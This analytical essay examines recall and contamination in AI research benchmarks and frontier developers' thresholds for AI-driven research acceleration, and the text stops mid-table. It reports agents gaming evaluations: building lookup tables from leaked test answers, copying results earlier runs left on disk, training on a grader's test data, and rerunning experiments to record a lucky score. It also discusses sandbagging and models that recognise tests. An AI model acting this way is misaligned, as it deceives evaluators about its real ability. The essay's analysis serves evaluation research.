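This is a good proposal, but it changes what should count as success. An agent that has the winning solution can win a medal by resubmitting it, so its score should be measured against the best solution it has read. If that solution has an error of 0.100, an agent that also gets 0.100 has added nothing, while one that gets 0.097 has made a 3% improvement that it couldn't have copied from that solution. Whether the improvement is new to the literature depends on what else people have published.

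AIRS-Bench has 20 tasks from recent research, each with a published best result. AIRA2 beat that result on 11 of them, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues read all the solution code and found problems with five of the 11.

The problems varied a great deal. For one set of financial questions, the agent downloaded the original dataset, found the test answers and built a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a published best of 0.78, but that score can't support any claim about research ability. On a programming task, the agent used a downloaded model that had probably been trained on the test problems. That model may have recalled the answers even if the agent didn't.

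On two other tasks, about how the meanings of two sentences relate, the agent chose models already trained for very similar judgements. Hambardzumyan and colleagues flag this as an unfair advantage, since the result reflects choosing a model more than inventing a method. They are right if the claim is about discovery, but if it is about speedup, the choice looks like good engineering, because a sensible researcher with the same problem would also start from a model that already compares sentences.

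Five of the six clean results came from tasks where the agent trained its models from scratch, and four of those five involved predicting properties of molecules. On one property, the agent reduced the error from 0.033 to 0.023, mostly by combining published networks and adding simple physics calculations, an approach that Hambardzumyan and colleagues compare to the techniques of Kaggle contestants. Improving on a published result with known methods is decent evidence for a speedup claim, but much weaker evidence that the agent can come up with new methods.

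### PaperBench and the authors' code

Starace and colleagues present PaperBench as a test of whether AI can replicate AI research. The prior knowledge most likely to inflate its scores is knowledge of the original code for the paper being replicated, which may include settings and small decisions that the paper leaves out. An agent replicating a new paper might have no such code to consult.

The ban on visiting the authors' code therefore targets the right knowledge, but it applies only during the test. The papers come from a 2024 conference, and a model trained since then may have learned from code that the authors released. The ban becomes less effective with each new generation of models, even if every agent obeys it.

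Evaluators could check for recall by looking in an agent's code for arbitrary details that appear in the authors' code but not in the paper. The agent may be remembering such details, as GPT-5.2 seemed to do with `edit_only`. Evaluators could also compare scores on equally difficult papers whose code came out before and after the model's training cutoff.

### ResearchGym and the missing method

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, try to keep the answer out of the training data as well as off the web. They took five papers recognized at 2025 conferences and removed each paper's main method from its code. They kept the data, the evaluation scripts and the older methods used for comparison. The agent has to invent a method that beats the older ones. The five tasks contain 39 subtasks, usually the same problem on different datasets.

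Garikaparthi and colleagues come closer than the other benchmark developers to claiming that their benchmark measures discovery. They tell agents to propose and test novel ideas, and say the benchmark measures whether agents can improve on state-of-the-art AI research by themselves.

This benchmark's precautions are much stricter than those of the others. It uses papers from conferences whose proceedings appeared after January 2025, because its main model, GPT-5, has a knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024. Two of the papers went online as early as October 2024, still after the cutoff. The agent can search the web, but only for material from before October 2024, and the software blocks 160 web addresses connected with the papers. Two authors also went through the code to remove traces of the missing method.

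Removing every trace of the original method proved difficult in a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones. That method builds on LoRA, a way of adapting a trained model with little compute. One of the older methods needed a file of LoRA code, so Garikaparthi and colleagues left it in, although they knew it might steer agents towards LoRA. They later examined more than 20 attempts at this task and found that each combined LoRA with a familiar way of protecting what the model had already learned.

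That recipe might have come from the leftover code or from the model's training. Either way, the agents weren't exploring very widely, even though they gave their methods different names.

#### One success in 15 runs

GPT-5 beat the strongest older method in only one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the smaller tasks on average. The successful run was on a task about explaining a model's predictions from data collected over time. Garikaparthi and colleagues report that this run also beat the method from the original paper.

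The result is less clear than that sounds, because the task has two measures:

| | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest older method | 0.448 | 0.573 |
| Method in the original paper | 0.463 | 0.602 |
| GPT-5's best run | 0.589 | 0.525 |

Higher scores are better on both measures. GPT-5 did much better than the original paper on the first measure but worse than even the older method on the second. Its 11.5% advantage over the older method is the average of a 31% gain on the first measure and an 8% loss on the second, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on how much a researcher cares about each.

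The precautions make it very unlikely that GPT-5 remembered the missing method, and its solution was different. Garikaparthi and colleagues consider the solution a novel method that complements the original. It scores each input by how much it separates the predicted category from the alternatives, averages over noisy copies of the data and smooths the result over time. Some of these parts are well known, and the precautions don't rule out that the whole method resembles one in another paper. Checking this would require a search like the one Gupta and Pruthi's experts carried out.

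#### Giving the agent the idea

Garikaparthi and colleagues also ran the tasks with a short description of the missing method's central idea, to find out whether agents failed because they lacked good ideas or because they couldn't carry them out. As with the speedrunning hints, the result also estimates how much a model would gain by remembering that idea.

With a hint, the average score rose from 39% to 53% of the original paper's result, but no hinted run beat the strongest older method. In one case, the agent described the idea correctly in its plan, then wrote code that never generated any of the data the method needed. Each task had only one hinted run and three ordinary runs, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. Still, remembering a paper's main idea wouldn't have been nearly enough for agents this unreliable to reproduce its result. A stronger agent would probably benefit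 more, so its testers would have more reason to worry about recall.

The precautions against recall depend on the model being tested. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose their five papers to suit GPT-5's cutoff, but they also tested Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4, an earlier model, was already trained on public web data up to March 2025, and three of the five papers were online by January 2025, so Opus 4.5 may have been trained on some of them. It did poorly overall, so recall can't have helped it much. But a high score from a 2026 model on the same papers would be hard to interpret.

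Testers can also leak answers by accident. In an early run on the time-series task, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 searched the disk, found results that earlier agents had left there, and copied them into its folder. Garikaparthi and colleagues fixed the leak before the final runs.

### Comparing the controls

Blocking web pages is easy and works equally well for every model, but it has no effect on what a model learned in training. Choosing papers published after the training cutoff addresses that too, but only until a model with a later cutoff is released. Comparing scores on older and newer papers, as FIRE-Bench does, requires far more tasks than most of these benchmarks have. Plagiarism detectors can keep working as models change, but they only catch solutions that closely resemble a known source.

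Private tasks stay uncontaminated longer than recent public ones because nobody publishes the answers. They especially suit a speedup claim, since the agent can still use its general knowledge but not memorised solutions. The drawback is that outsiders have to trust whoever holds the tasks, as they do with Anthropic's training-speed task. For a discovery claim, the evaluator also has to compare the agent's result with the best published work.

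For a newly trained model, the four benchmarks leave these gaps:

| Benchmark | Stated claim | Main control on recall | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrunning benchmark | Agents can reproduce known improvements in training | None, though runs with and without hints give a comparison | The model has probably trained on the records |
| MLE-bench | Agents have real-world engineering skills | Bans on looking up solutions, a plagiarism detector, and tests of GPT-4o's familiarity with the tasks | A remembered solution can pass if the code looks different, and the GPT-4o tests don't cover newer models |
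| PaperBench | Agents can replicate AI research | A ban on visiting the authors' code | The model may have learned from that code in training |
| ResearchGym | Agents can improve on state-of-the-art research | Papers from after GPT-5's cutoff, with the method removed and related web pages blocked | Newer models may have read the papers, and a winning method may resemble other published work |

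## When the claim is that a model lacks a capability

Most of the gaps in these benchmarks matter much less when a model fails. Prior knowledge can help a model pass a test it would otherwise fail, but it seldom makes a capable model fail. If a model may have read the answers and still can't produce them, contamination gives us little reason to doubt the failure.

A third kind of claim is that a model can't do something dangerous. People support this claim with a rule-out test, in which the model's failure is meant to show that it lacks the capability. In AI research, one worry is that a model could do so much of a company's research that progress outruns the company's methods for assessing and limiting risk. The developer tests for this by giving the model tasks that any model with that capability should manage, and is reassured if it fails.

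### What a failure and a pass tell us

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has the capability. A capable model passes the test 95% of the time. An incapable model passes 10% of the time if the test is clean, but 50% of the time if it is contaminated, because it can often recall the answers. (These numbers are invented.) Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be capable and 800 would not:

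| | Clean test | Contaminated test |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models that fail | 10 | 10 |
| Incapable models that fail | 720 | 400 |
| **Chance that a model is capable after a failure** | **1.4%** | **2.4%** |
| Capable models that pass | 190 | 190 |
| Incapable models that pass | 80 | 400 |
| **Chance that a model is capable after a pass** | **70%** | **32%** |

After a failure, the chance that the model is capable falls from 20% to about 1% or 2%, so contamination hardly matters. After a pass, the chance rises to 70% on the clean test but only to 32% on the contaminated one. A pass on the contaminated test is still some evidence of capability, since 32% is more than 20%.

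Contamination also makes failures rarer. Of the 1,000 models, 730 fail the clean test but only 410 fail the contaminated one, so a developer with a harmless model is less likely to get reassurance. If incapable models passed as often as capable ones, 95% of the time, the test would be useless, because the chance that a model is capable would stay at 20% whatever the result.

Recall can occasionally lower a score, because a memory can be out of date. Anthropic describes a session in which a user asked Claude Mythos Preview whether Anthropic's API accepts two user messages in a row. The model first said yes, then switched to no after recalling an old line of documentation. A quick test showed that the first answer was right. Such a failure isn't misleading about the model's abilities, because the same outdated memory would affect its real work.

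### When a failure misleads

The low chance that a model is capable after failing depends on capable models nearly always passing. If something made them pass only 60% of the time, 80 of the 200 would fail, and a model that failed the clean test would have a 10% chance of being capable, about seven times the earlier figure. When a test is used to rule out a capability, anything that hides ability is therefore a bigger problem than contamination.

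Weak tools can hide much of a model's capability. On Anthropic's task of optimising low-level code, Claude Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster with the company's standard agent software and 427 times faster with an experimental version. A human expert would need eight hours to reach a 200x speedup and 40 hours to reach 300x, so the same model either just misses the eight-hour mark or easily passes the 40-hour mark, depending on the software.

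One precaution is to give the model many attempts and count the best. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran each test 30 times and usually reported the highest score. The highest score suits a test meant to rule out a capability, because a model that succeeds once in 30 attempts may well have it. An average would be better for forecasting how much time the model saves.

A model can also fail because it runs out of time. Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Opus 5 a budget of $10,000 and 24 hours to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to its near-identical relative. One run produced 17 unranked designs and the other produced none, while Claude Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work. Anthropic treats this as a real weakness and may be right, but two runs can't show whether a longer deadline or an instruction to check less would have fixed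 it.

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Refusals also lower scores, but they are easier to spot. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 tended to refuse on some biology tests, so it took several scores from an earlier version without the safety training. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 found no sandbagging, but monitoring could miss a model that recognises tests and doesn't mention it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that future models will get better at telling tests from real use while saying so less often. He agrees with Anthropic that this hasn't distorted the results much so far.

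Finally, a model may have the dangerous capability even if it fails the task. In another of Anthropic's tests, the model has to write a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) for an unfamiliar programming language. Opus 5 passed 80.9% of the harder checks, below the required 90%. But a model could presumably speed up AI research a great deal without being able to write compilers. Opus 5 also fell short of the threshold on a forecasting task that Mythos 5 had passed, although Anthropic considers the two models comparable at AI research. A single failed task is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the capability, unless there is a good argument that the capability requires being able to do that task.

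### How Anthropic's tests stopped ruling anything out

Anthropic used to rely on two sets of automated research tasks as rule-out tests. One set consists of short engineering problems, such as the compiler and training-speed tasks, and the other of smaller versions of projects its researchers have worked on. For the second set, Anthropic set a threshold of 0.6. A score below it would rule out that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, while a score above it would only call for closer scrutiny.

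Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 and Mythos Preview scored 0.65. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it described the engineering set as saturated or close to it, meaning that models passed so much of the set that it no longer helped to rule out a capability.

Mythos Preview did better still in April. For each engineering task, Anthropic had estimated how long a human expert would need to reach certain scores:

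| Task | Mythos Preview | Highest mark | Estimated human time | Cleared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimise low-level code | 399x faster | 300x | 40 hours | Yes |
| Forecast a time series (lower is better) | Error of 4.55 | Below 5.3 | 40 hours | Yes |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | 30.9 | 12 | 4 hours | Yes |
| Write a compiler | 77.2% | 90% | 40 hours | No |

It also cleared the four-to-eight-hour mark on the training-speed task. By Anthropic's summary, the model cleared every four-hour and eight-hour mark and two of the three 40-hour marks. Elsewhere in the same system card, Anthropic says that the model beat top human performance on all these tasks, which doesn't fit the compiler result. Anthropic concludes that the tasks no longer provide evidence that models fall short of its threshold for automated research.

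Anthropic could reach this conclusion without knowing why the models passed. Once models pass a rule-out test, whether through skill or recall, it can no longer show that they lack the capability. The reason they passed matters only if someone wants to use the passes as evidence of danger.

Developers can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but the new one may soon saturate too. By July 2026, Anthropic had added a version of the training-speed task that starts from already optimised code. Mythos 5 made this code 8 times faster and Opus 5 made it 14 times faster, so both exceeded the 4x mark in the first results Anthropic published for them.

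### Surveys and judgement instead of tests

Once the tests were saturated, Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, given up to three months of work on the model's tools. Two said it already could, and three said it probably could with that work. When Anthropic contacted these five again, each had either been thinking of a different or easier standard or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported the result as 0 out of 16.

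The survey for Mythos Preview had 18 respondents. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic didn't follow up this time, but suspects that the numbers would have fallen if it had.

They may well have, but Anthropic followed up only with people who said yes, so the count could go down but not up. If it had also questioned the 11 who said no, one or two might have switched to yes. The surveys also seem insensitive to progress. Before any follow-up, 5 of 16 people gave a positive answer about Opus 4.6 and apparently 5 of 18 did about Mythos Preview, although the newer model was much more capable. With so few respondents, we can't tell whether opinion changed.

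Anthropic gives more weight to a qualitative judgement. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, talked to employees, watched how research was going and concluded that Mythos Preview wasn't close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic admits that the basis for this judgement is hard to show outsiders, because the model does so well on any task defined clearly enough for a formal test.

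Anthropic does publish some examples of failures. In one, the model had finished optimising a program but then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, in search of a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best when the typical time was about 7.58. No competent researcher should do this, but Anthropic picked the examples from internal reports of problems, and a similar search would turn up mistakes by human researchers too. To count as rule-out evidence, the mistakes must be ones a capable researcher would rarely make, or would make much less often than the model does.

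Judging a model by its daily work at its developer avoids contamination, as METR's trials did. But the developer's own employees make the judgement, and nobody else can repeat it.

Anthropic also tracks an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. The company says it can be reasonably sure that AI isn't accelerating its progress if this index shows no acceleration. But with Mythos Preview the trend became steeper, by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3 depending on where the comparison starts. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depended on its largely unpublished evidence that human research had caused the gains.

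#### What Anthropic uses now

The July 2026 system card for Opus 5 still reports the research tasks, but only to compare models. Anthropic bases its decision mainly on daily use, supported by the index and by partly published internal measures of how much AI speeds up its work. It also argues, in a kind of rule-out test, that if Opus 5 were a big practical advance on Mythos 5, staff would have started using it more than they have.

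In September, Anthropic also concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace the company's researchers. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), external testing supported this conclusion, and METR was among the outside evaluators.

Anthropic's *Announcements* lists two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that the company says high-stakes risks from misalignment remain low. That is different from saying that the models can't automate research.

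### Two ways to misread a pass

When a model passes a test that may be contaminated, the developer could mistake memorised answers for a dangerous capability and take unnecessary precautions. It could also dismiss a real capability as memorisation and release a dangerous model without the precautions it needs.

Whether to take precautions after a test result depends on how much worse it is to miss a capable model than to take an unnecessary precaution. In the example, 190 capable and 400 incapable models pass the contaminated test. Precautions for all 590 are worthwhile if a miss is more than 400/190, or about 2.1, times as bad as an unnecessary precaution. After a pass on the clean test, the threshold is only 80/190, or about 0.4 times. So if a miss is 10 times as bad, the developer should take precautions after a pass on either test, and contamination doesn't affect the decision. After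 a failure on the contaminated test, precautions would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than 40 times as bad.

This depends heavily on the starting probability. If it were 2% instead of 20%, a miss would have to be about 26 times as bad as unnecessary precautions to justify taking them after a contaminated pass, and about 5 times as bad after a clean one. If a miss were 10 times as bad, contamination would change the decision, because precautions would be justified only after a clean pass.

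For a severe risk, dismissing a real pass is probably the worse mistake. This assumes that the harm would be large and hard to undo, that the precautions would actually reduce it, and that they can be lifted later if the alarm was false. A long pause in development is less reversible than it seems, because a less careful competitor may take the lead in the meantime. Repeated false alarms might also lead people to ignore the next one.

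Some precautions are easy enough to take that the developer needn't settle whether the model has the capability. After Opus 4.5, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every more capable frontier model, so that it wouldn't have to rely on a difficult judgement about whether the model had crossed the threshold. For known chemical and biological weapons, it likewise applies safeguards even though it finds it hard to be sure what a model can do.

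A developer that thinks a pass was memorised can also test the model again on private tasks. Suppose a model has a 32% chance of being capable after passing the contaminated test. Passing a clean test would raise that chance to about 82%, and failing it would lower it to about 3%. These figures assume that the two tests go wrong for unrelated reasons. If the same weak tools held the model back in the second test, a failure there would be much less reassuring.

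## What safety frameworks say they measure

AI companies' safety frameworks describe the capabilities the companies want to rule out, the severe dangers they will look for, and how they plan to respond to those dangers. A capability threshold is a level of ability that calls for stronger precautions. The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, matched each level of capability with required precautions. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause if it couldn't put those precautions in place in time. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on such frameworks.

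When a company announces that a model is below a threshold, the wording of the threshold determines what the company is claiming about the world. Whether recalled knowledge should count towards the result therefore depends on that wording.

### The thresholds for AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has a threshold for AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. It covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. Anthropic will consider the threshold met under either of two conditions:

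- **Replacement.** Its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.
- **Acceleration.** The company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, and automated research or engineering is plausibly a substantial cause of it.

Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, which together is equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale. Two such years in one would be an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

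Anthropic has changed its wording several times. In March 2025, it had separate thresholds for automating entry-level research and for dramatic acceleration. Version 3.0 of its framework, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 that it meant progress in AI capabilities.

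The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two levels for "AI self-improvement". A model reached the "High" level if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The "Critical" level required either a superhuman research agent or a pace of development, sustained for several months, that produced a new generation of models in about a fifth of the time it took in 2024. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework.

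Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had two levels in its 2025 versions. One was for a model whose use had made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The other was for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

All three frameworks therefore cover both acceleration and replacement, but they measure acceleration differently. OpenAI's High level is about help to individual researchers, which is close to what Anthropic's staff survey measured. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks measure the pace of progress itself. A model could easily be a good assistant to every researcher without doubling that pace.

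### Where the wording lets recall count

When a threshold is defined by how much a model accelerates research, progress the model makes by recalling known methods counts toward it. Anthropic's wording does not require the methods to be new. If a model doubles the rate of progress by applying published methods faster than people can, the company's safety work has half as long to keep up.

But recall may not be enough to cross the threshold. Suppose a model makes all known-method work instantaneous and doesn't help with anything else. If known-method work takes up a share *w* of researchers' time, then:

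$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{1-w}$$

To double researchers' output, *w* must be at least 50%. Doubling progress requires a much larger increase in output. Anthropic estimates a 40x uplift, which would mean known methods have to account for 97.5% of the work. Redwood estimates about 5x, which would lower that share to 80%.

If Anthropic's estimate is right, a model that only applies known methods could hardly cross the acceleration threshold, because the small remainder of original work would limit the overall speedup. Such a model might cross it if Redwood is right. This calculation is rough, since a model could also speed up progress by using scarce computing power more efficiently, but it shows that the threshold's wording alone doesn't determine how much discovery is required.

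A replacement threshold implicitly includes discovery, because finding new methods is part of the job of Anthropic's research scientists. The company attributes much of the improvement in Claude Mythos Preview to advances they made. A model that could do everything except find new methods would not fully substitute for them. A test on which a model can score well with published methods therefore covers only part of the work it would need to do to meet this threshold.

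Anthropic's condition refers to all of its scientists and engineers, and Google DeepMind's level refers to any team working on improving AI. Some of those teams presumably exist to find new methods. A company doesn't need new methods from many of its engineers, which would be a good reason to set a separate threshold for replacing them, but these two thresholds cover more than those engineers.

OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold states the requirement openly. *Path to Astra* says that a model at the Critical level, if suitably equipped, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without a human directing it at every stage. A model that could only recite published flaws would not qualify.

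#### Evidence about one condition used for the other

Anthropic connects the two conditions in its system card for Mythos Preview. Its main evidence was that the model didn't seem close to replacing researchers. It accepted that a model might still speed up progress dramatically through narrow abilities, but thought this unlikely by default. It argued that so much talent and computing power already go into improving AI that dramatic acceleration would require either the ability to replace many senior researchers or extreme specialised skill, which staff would notice.

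The calculation above gives this argument some support, since the rest of the work soon limits progress even when help with one part is very fast. But the argument depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, which Anthropic and Redwood disagree about. This is also the assumption that matters most for recall, because a model that knows published methods very well but has few ideas of its own might accelerate research without being able to replace a senior researcher.

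### Why the acceleration must be attributable to AI

Anthropic wants its threshold to catch the early stages of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development and the resulting models speed it up further. But a company can also make faster progress for ordinary reasons, such as hiring more people, buying more chips or building better tools. Any of these would trigger a threshold based only on overall pace, so Anthropic also requires a plausible link to automated research or engineering.

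The requirement is reasonable, but it makes the threshold hard to apply, because nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that progress runs at 2.2 times its old rate, with extra computing accounting for a factor of 1.5 and AI for the other 1.47. It is unclear whether AI has caused a doubling, since neither factor alone reaches two.

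The policy compares progress with the rate Anthropic would expect and also with the fastest rate it has sustained without much help from AI over at least three generations of models. If the expected rate allows for the extra computing, progress is only 1.47 times as fast as expected and the threshold isn't met. If the expected rate doesn't allow for it, progress is more than twice as fast as expected, and whether the threshold is met depends on whether AI's share of the increase is "substantial". The policy sets no minimum share.

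In its system cards, Anthropic looks for an "AI-attributable" acceleration of 2x, which suggests that AI has to supply the whole factor of two. On that reading, AI's contribution in the example is well below the threshold. Someone who had read only the policy could reasonably expect a lower threshold.

The requirement that progress be attributable to AI excludes progress with other causes, but it applies whether the AI recalled a method or invented it. If Claude debugs a training run with a technique from an old manual and the run finishes a week earlier, AI caused the speedup. Counting that speedup seems right for a threshold about acceleration.

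### The slope test

Anthropic uses its index of combined benchmarks, the Anthropic ECI, to find out whether AI progress has sped up. It adapted the method from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale, so models can be compared without all taking the same tests. In April 2026, the data covered about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic.

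Anthropic then plots the index over time for its own models, keeping only those that set a new high. It picks a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the models before it and another to those after it, and divides the two slopes:

$$\text{slope ratio} = \frac{\text{points gained per year after the breakpoint}}{\text{points gained per year before it}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the index is rising at the same rate as before, and a ratio of 2 means that it is rising twice as fast. This corresponds to a doubling of progress only if multiplying scale by a given factor always adds the same number of points. An 81-fold increase, for example, would then add twice as many points as a ninefold increase.

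The result depends heavily on the breakpoint. Suppose a company releases five models at six-month intervals, and they score 100, 105, 110, 115 and 130. Progress was steady until the last model, which jumped. For simplicity, we can measure each slope from its first model to its last:

| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | 10 | 16.7 | 1.7 |
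| Third model | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Fourth model | 10 | 30 | 3.0 |

Every row uses the same data. An early breakpoint averages the jump with the slower progress before it, while a late one isolates the jump. With so few models, one unusually good release can raise the ratio from below 2 to well above it.

Anthropic tried three breakpoints for Mythos Preview, at the three models before it, and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. It also removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the result held, and recalculated the index as it would have looked at each earlier release to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first comes out. The company describes the ratio as relatively stable in one part of the card, but concludes in another that the size of the bend varied significantly under these checks, so the direction of the bend seems more certain than its size.

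Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. Anthropic says the choice of benchmarks is the greatest source of uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could raise or lower the score.

#### How contamination would change the ratio

Anthropic uses the index to rule out acceleration by AI. Because the index is a ratio of slopes, contamination can hide real acceleration as well as cause false alarms. The usual reasoning about rule-out tests, that contamination can only cause false alarms because it raises scores, therefore doesn't apply.

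Contamination that grows steadily makes a real acceleration look smaller. Suppose true ability rises by 10 points a year before the breakpoint and 20 after it, so the rate of progress doubles. If each new model has also seen more of the benchmarks than the last, and this adds 5 points a year throughout, the measured slopes are 15 and 25, and their ratio is about 1.7 instead of 2.

Contamination that starts late has the opposite effect. If true ability keeps rising by 10 points a year but leaked answers add another 10 points a year after the breakpoint, the ratio is 2 even though ability isn't improving any faster. To interpret the ratio, Anthropic would need to know whether models have been exposed to the benchmarks and how that exposure has changed over time. Its heavy use of internal benchmarks probably helps, since those are less likely to be in the training data. Recalculating the index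 with only benchmarks that have never been public would be a useful check.

By July 2026, Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 at 162.1 on the index (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Claude Mythos 5 at 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4), so the two were indistinguishable. Both were above the trend from before Mythos Preview. Anthropic saw no sign of a further change in slope, though it called the evidence inconclusive.

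### Why Anthropic didn't credit AI for the rise

Even the lowest ratio was close to 2, so the decision depended on what had caused the rise. Anthropic gave four reasons for not attributing a doubling to AI.

The most direct evidence concerns the source of the improvement. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they confirmed that they had made those advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. The company admits that this is the evidence it can least support in public, though it gave outside reviewers more detail. The interviews seem to be good evidence about major ideas, but they are weaker evidence about many small savings, because a researcher may not remember how much debugging a model did months earlier.

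Anthropic also points out that the index is backward-looking. The rise that ends with Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any AI help came from earlier models. This is a fair reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview, but it also means the index can't rule out that Mythos Preview greatly accelerates research, because that effect would appear only in the scores of its successors.

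The other two reasons are the estimate that a fourfold productivity gain makes overall progress less than twice as fast, and the finding that contributions by the model first reported as major turned out to be smaller on inspection. Both are relevant to what Mythos Preview might do next, which the index can't show.

Together, these reasons make an AI-caused doubling in April 2026 look unlikely, but Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

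### What the system cards claim for the tests

Anthropic's policy defines the threshold in some detail but doesn't name the tests that will determine whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic says it can't yet specify them in advance, and instead asks for analysis and arguments that make a strong case. It therefore has to connect scores with the threshold in its system cards.

Anthropic does this fairly well in its July 2026 card for Opus 5, which assesses the two conditions separately. For replacement, it relies mainly on staff who used the model in their daily work. For acceleration, it relies on the index and on internal measures that combine productivity estimates with records of how much research work uses AI. These measures indicate a real speedup, but less than a sustained doubling, and one that comes more from carrying out engineering than from research judgement. Such a speedup counts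 in full towards the acceleration condition, but a model that provided it could still be far from meeting the replacement condition.

Anthropic also states clearly in the card that it now uses scores on the saturated research tasks only to compare models. But the results table still lists estimates of human working time beside those scores. A reader who skips to the table could easily conclude that Opus 5 does 40 hours of expert research work, which is more than Anthropic claims.

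Prior knowledge gets much less attention. The Mythos Preview card has a section on contamination, but it covers general benchmarks: the SWE-bench tests of software repair and two sets of questions about images. The part about AI research tasks doesn't discuss contamination, although Anthropic did catch one case of leaked answers when it checked for cheating. On the forecasting task, the model found the grader's test data and trained on it. If the model had seen that data before the test, the log would not have shown it.

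The AI research part of the Opus 5 card doesn't discuss recall either. Anthropic published a detailed description of the tasks in February 2026, and Opus 5's knowledge cutoff is May 2026, so its training data may have included that description. This probably raised the scores very little, because a description is much less useful than a solution and Anthropic keeps its reference code private. The harder version of the training-speed task also starts from optimised code, which removes some of the easy gains from well-known tricks. But Anthropic doesn't say which published methods that code contains.

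These omissions matter more for replacement than for acceleration. The best evidence about replacement is a single unpublished machine learning task that outside testers gave to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's biology thresholds separate known from novel work. One covers help in producing known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and another covers replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds. For the second threshold, Anthropic chose a design task with unpublished sequences and objectives so that it could measure skill without contamination from training data.

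### Outside review and the November decision

Anthropic's policy also calls for periodic Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all its models together, and for outside review of them. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR has questioned the methodology of a Risk Report while affirming that the risk is low. These judgements are compatible, because a reviewer may have other grounds for thinking a model safe and still find that the published argument doesn't establish it. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to reuse the method on a stronger model, because agreement about today's risk doesn't carry over to that model.

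In November 2026, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That is so close to Anthropic's threshold of two that small differences in the baseline could change whether the threshold has been reached.

In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company also admitted it hadn't always noticed a significant acceleration immediately and might miss one again. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

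One day earlier, Anthropic had concluded in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows for this by referring to a doubling that Anthropic observes "or expects".

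The decision shows that the acceleration condition can be met before Anthropic thinks any existing model could replace its researchers. It also changes what evidence would be useful, because test scores measure only existing models. Forecasting the next year's progress from them requires an argument about how scores translate into faster research, which Anthropic would have to defend even if every test were free of contamination.

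On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. In the same post, he recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times. The source of a model's knowledge hardly matters for this decision, because a model that speeds up the next generation by applying old methods leaves people as little time to check the results as one that invents new methods.

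### What the frameworks state and omit

The table covers only the wording of the AI research thresholds, in the versions described above.

| Framework | Acceleration | Replacement | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
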